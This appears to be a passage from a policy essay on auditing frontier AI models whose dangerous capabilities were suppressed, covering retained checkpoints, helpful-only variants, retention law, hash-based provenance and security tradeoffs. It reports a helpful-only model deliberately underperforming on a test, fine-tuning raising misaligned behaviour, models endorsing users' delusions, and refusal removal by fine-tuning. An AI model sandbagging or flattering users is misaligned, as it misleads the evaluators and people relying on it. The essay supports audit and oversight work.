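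Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum for frontier models under the EU's Code and think companies clearly could provide AL2 now. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The lowest level, AL1, includes checkpoints and helpful-only versions, so an auditor could reasonably ask for a pre-suppression checkpoint even when a developer releases a minor update. With AL1, the auditor could find out what an unlearned model used to know, but would need the fine-tuning in AL2 to find out how easily that knowledge comes back.

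The levels work less well for filtered training data. An auditor would like an estimate of how much hazardous material got past the filter. Charnock and colleagues list such estimates among the information a company might disclose, but AL2 provides no more information about training data than AL1 does, and AL1 provides mostly a list of topics. Auditors get details of the filtering process only at AL3. Alder, the hypothetical company that trained only a filtered model, could therefore provide AL2 access without producing the records that would best support its low score. However, companies can mix levels, so Alder could share those records without offering white-box access.

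Charnock and colleagues' scheme covers sharing existing model versions. Bowen and colleagues would also require companies to create one where necessary. Neither proposal requires companies to keep a checkpoint.

### Is there a legal duty to keep one?

A law that requires developers to keep a checkpoint for auditors is hard to find. The closest rules require them to keep documents. The New York State Senate's 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill that lawmakers later amended, required developers to record their safety tests and results and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The EU's Code similarly requires developers to keep evaluation records for at least ten years.

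Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the state's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, annual audits begin in 2028 for the largest developers. That text gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but developers may require auditors to read the materials on site and take no copies. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

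The audit provisions in that text don't mention checkpoints, and they concern a different kind of audit, which checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. An auditor could still argue that a checkpoint is reasonably necessary if the framework relies on a score that came from it. But that wouldn't help if the developer had already deleted the file, because a right to see materials doesn't require the developer to keep them.

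Other states may require even less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law closely follows those of California and New York but adds a compulsory audit, among other things. Bowen and colleagues point out that SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also did not explicitly require results from before and after mitigation.

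*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that US states have enacted modest measures that resemble industry practice, while the most demanding bills have failed. If that pattern continues, a requirement to keep pre-suppression checkpoints will be more likely to become law once several leading developers already keep them.

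Some professional guidance calls for preserving checkpoints. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists snapshots of unreleased weights, taken at defined points in development, as evidence for auditors. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, recommend keeping checkpoints so that investigators can work out what went wrong after an incident. Developers can ignore both recommendations, but an auditor could write either into a contract.

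### Which copy counts as "before"?

Such a contract would have to specify which checkpoint the developer must keep. Many developers suppress capabilities at several stages, so "the model before safety training" could mean more than one checkpoint.

Suppose a company filters some virology papers out of its pretraining data and finishes pretraining in March. In April, it trains the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In May, it trains the model on long practical tasks, and in June it makes the model unlearn the virology that the filter missed. The March copy contains that virology but follows instructions badly. The copy from the end of May also contains it and can do practical work, but refuses to help with anything dangerous. The company has no copy from before the filtering.

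The copy from the end of May would be the most useful to an auditor, who could remove its refusals with fine-tuning. A contract should therefore require a copy from just before each measure that might lower a dangerous capability, instead of a single "pre-safety" model.

This rule fails when the developer mixes safety data into all of training, because no trained checkpoint predates the suppression. In that case, the contract could require copies at regular intervals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that checkpoints let evaluators follow how a model's capabilities change during training. If five successive copies scored 35, 52, 64, 41 and 27 percent on a test of hazardous biology, the model must once have known enough to score 64, and something later lowered the score. If the scores never rose above 27, the model might never have learned the material, or training might have suppressed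 it as fast as the model learned it. The auditor would need a fine-tuning test to tell which had happened.

An early copy may also lack skills that the model gained later. For example, an auditor who tested only Kimi K3 would have missed the hacking skills that Kimi K3.1 Pro gained from further training.

Testing both the checkpoint and the released model and taking the higher score can still miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a task requires both virology and long-term planning. If the checkpoint can do the virology but not the planning, and the released model can plan well but has unlearned the virology, both will fail. An attacker who restored the released model's knowledge of virology might succeed.

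The auditor therefore has to combine the knowledge and the skill. The most direct way is to fine-tune the released model on virology. The auditor could also let the released model consult the old copy during the task, which requires no training but may work less smoothly. The most faithful method would be to repeat all the later training on the old copy without the suppression. That could be very expensive if the later training was long, so it makes sense only when other evidence suggests the model is close to a danger threshold.

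### How long to keep it

Storing a checkpoint is cheap, so the main cost is protecting the file for as long as it exists.

The rules for keeping documents are a poor guide to how long developers should keep a pre-suppression checkpoint. A ten-year-old test report does little harm if it leaks, but a model without safeguards might do more. Requiring developers to keep the checkpoint for as long as the released model is deployed also sets no clear end date for an open-weight model, since people can go on using their copies after the developer withdraws it.

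A developer could instead keep the checkpoint until the audit is finished and the period for disputing the results has ended, then keep only the scores and the records of how it ran the tests. Another evaluator might want to repeat the work, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues give for stable access to old versions. But the checkpoint is most useful around release, when people are deciding what precautions the model needs. In cybersecurity, it may also become less valuable to a thief fairly soon, since AISI found open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That reasoning is weaker for biology if developers of open models get better at filtering hazardous material.

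Model updates complicate any fixed retention period. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns fairness audits, argues that evidence no longer covers the model in use once the provider has changed it. The same is true of evidence about capability. If a developer retrains a model in the autumn and then repeats the unlearning, the spring checkpoint doesn't show what the retrained model could do before the unlearning. The developer would need to keep a new pre-unlearning checkpoint and could then delete the old one, unless someone was still investigating the spring version.

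A developer may not need to store a whole extra model. When Che and colleagues unlearned biology with RMU, they changed only three of the Llama model's 32 layers. A developer that did the same could keep the original three layers and put them back for a test. Those layers would be of little use to a thief without the rest of the model if it is closed, but if it is open, they would be nearly as dangerous as the full checkpoint because the other 29 are already public.

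### Proving that it is the real ancestor

A developer that wanted to hide a capability could give the auditor a weaker model and claim it was the pre-suppression checkpoint. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn that companies may have a commercial reason to use one version for tests and another for customers. They suggest giving every version a unique identifier, which need not reveal anything about the model.

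An identifier is more convincing if it is calculated from the file itself. A hash is a short string of characters calculated this way, and changing even one of the model's weights would produce a different hash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing weights and recording how each version descends from the last. If the developer gives the auditor a hash on the day it saves a checkpoint, it can't later substitute another file without the auditor noticing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, propose keeping such records in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype of a similar log for fine-tuning and deployment.

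A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that the released model came from it. To check that, the auditor can repeat part of the training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) develops this idea for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider seals records of its work as it goes, and the auditor later chooses parts of the run to repeat and compares the results. If a developer faked one of the 20 recorded stages in an unlearning run, an auditor who repeated five at random would have only a 25 percent chance of picking the fake. But unlearning is short compared with pretraining, so the auditor could often repeat all 20.

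The method has practical limits. The auditor needs compatible hardware and software, and the team tested it on controlled runs with public data. The auditor also currently sees the checkpoints and training data for each repeated stage. For a dangerous model, the developer could have to hand over the file it most wants to protect. The team hopes to replace this disclosure with a mathematical proof that keeps the weights private.

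A developer can conclusively prove that a checkpoint is an ancestor of the released model and still mislead an auditor. For example, the developer could make a model unlearn virology in May without telling anyone, then run a second, milder round in June. A copy saved between the two rounds is a true ancestor, and repeating the June round would confirm this, but tests of that copy would miss most of the virology capability the model had in April. The auditor can prevent this by getting hashes throughout training and choosing which copy to test, instead of accepting the one the developer offers.

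The auditor also needs to know that the released model in these records is the one customers use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify confirming this as an unsolved problem for investigators with black-box access, because a provider can change the model behind its service without telling anyone.

### Is a helpful-only model a fair substitute?

Evaluators often use a helpful-only model instead of an old checkpoint, because the checkpoint may be missing or follow instructions badly. This usually works well for factual knowledge, as FAR.AI found with Llama 3.

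But a model labeled helpful-only may still refuse to answer. In tests in 2026, the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did. An auditor who assumed that every failure showed a lack of ability would have underestimated both models.

Removing refusals may also leave other kinds of suppression in place. Alibaba's Qwen models avoid or slant their answers on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. One Qwen3.5 model refused such questions or gave the official line 93.5 percent of the time, with refusals accounting for 21 percentage points. After someone removed the internal signals associated with refusing, the model stopped refusing but gave the official line 96.5 percent of the time. Counting only refusals would have made the removal look completely successful, although the model had become no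 more forthcoming.

Some helpful-only models also underperform on purpose. In one arithmetic test, a model receives a goal and learns that a high score would interfere with it. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version, which tended to recognise the situation as a test. Most audits don't give a model a reason to fail, so the effect on a normal capability score may be small, but a surprisingly low score is still a reason to read the model's written reasoning.

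Fine-tuning can also change a model's character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7 percent on a measure of misaligned behaviour before further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on some datasets, including harmless ones, as much as tripled that score. An auditor who fine-tunes a helpful-only model to bring out more of its capabilities may therefore also make it less safe to run.

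Many helpful-only models agree with users who express delusions. In a trial where novices use such a model to plan laboratory work, the model might approve a bad plan that a more critical assistant would have corrected. The trial would then understate how much help the underlying model could give.

Models trained only to comply with harmful requests tend to develop these problems. Developers can avoid some of them by also training the model to have a consistent helpful-only character. Such models show less misalignment and follow system instructions better, but they still agree too readily with users. Some versions also deliberately did badly in the arithmetic test, occasionally even when nobody had given them a goal.

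An auditor should therefore test the substitute before relying on it, by measuring how often it still refuses and comparing it with the released model on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. If the released model completes 60 percent of ordinary laboratory planning tasks and the helpful-only model completes 45 percent, tests of the helpful-only model will probably understate the released model's dangerous skill as well.

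### The security case against keeping a copy

Developers have good reasons to be wary of preserving and sharing these checkpoints. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that theft is a particular risk for organisations that keep pre-mitigation weights, and that making a helpful-only model outside the normal training process creates new risks. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators may also create risks through carelessness, as in Tlaie and Farrell's example of one who leaves login details in an unsecured place.

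Keeping an extra, unsuppressed copy of a model is most dangerous when the suppression works best. A company with a closed model already has to protect the released model's weights. If the suppression is refusal training or weak unlearning, a thief who took those weights could remove it with a little fine-tuning, so an unsuppressed copy would save the thief only some effort. An employee who can send prompts but can't change the weights would gain much more from the copy. If the company used effective data filtering or the strongest unlearning, a twin trained on unfiltered data or a checkpoint from before the unlearning would give a thief knowledge that the released model can't easily supply.

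Some people would rather developers never made a helpful-only model. If a model's values are supposed to stop it from helping someone seize power, a copy without those values could let someone, possibly an employee of the developer, get around that protection. Developers could instead train models that are useful in-house but still refuse to help anyone seize power.

That is a strong argument against giving staff a helpful-only model for everyday work, but a weaker argument against creating one temporarily for a test. Without the test, the company would have to guess what an attacker could do after removing the refusals, while attackers who obtained the weights could find out.

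A compromise is to fine-tune a model for one evaluation and delete it afterwards. This suits helpful-only models well, because the developer can make another from the released model if someone disputes the result. It suits pre-unlearning checkpoints less well, because fine-tuning the released model may not bring back everything the deleted checkpoint knew. The auditor should therefore test the checkpoint before the developer deletes it, and keep its hash and scores.

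### Testing without handing over the weights

An auditor can test a dangerous copy at the developer's site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations because the developer keeps control of the weights while outsiders get deeper access. In 2025 they thought such evaluations were not yet feasible across borders, since AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. These obstacles are smaller within one country. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and METR now has staff inside Anthropic.

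Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, escorts for visitors, and access limited to what each evaluator needs. These take staff time, which may be scarce just before a release, but they don't require new technology.

If an auditor tests a model on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read the questions and train its next model to answer or avoid them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure access protect the developer's secrets but neglect the evaluator's. A neutral intermediary with access to both the model and the test could address this, but developers would have to give up some control.

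Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The developer loads the model, the evaluator submits the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising technical way to protect the inputs, but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Enclaves may therefore be useful for a multiple-choice test of an old checkpoint well before they can support a long hacking exercise.

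If the developer refuses to keep a pre-suppression copy, the auditor can ask to fine-tune the released model on the developer's servers. The developer would run the training, let the auditor test the result and then delete it. The fine-tuned model would be the kind the developer wanted to avoid, so it would need the same isolation as a stored copy, but for a few hours or days instead of years.

The table compares the main options. The cost and risk entries are rough judgements, since no one seems to have priced the options side by side.

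| Option | What it reveals | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the earlier scores and a hash | What the developer's own tests found before suppression | Very low | The developer tested badly or reported selectively |
| Keep the checkpoint and test it on site | What the model knew before suppression, but not skills it gained later | Low for storage, higher for security | Theft, or misuse by staff |
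| Make a helpful-only model | What refusals hide, but not what unlearning hides | Moderate | Misuse, and scores that are too low if the training goes badly |
| Fine-tune the released model | How easily suppressed knowledge returns, together with later skills | Moderate | A temporary unguarded model, and doubt about what the fine-tuning taught |
| Train an unfiltered twin | How much knowledge a data filter kept out | Very high at full size | A new dangerous model that need not have existed |

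A developer that relied on refusal training could satisfy most auditors with a temporary helpful-only model. For unlearning, the old checkpoint and a fine-tuning test give an auditor different information, so the auditor would want both. Keeping just the earlier score and a hash is still much better than keeping nothing, especially if an outsider watched the original test. A developer that filtered its data can offer its filtering records and a fine-tuning test instead of a second full-sized model trained on the unfiltered data.
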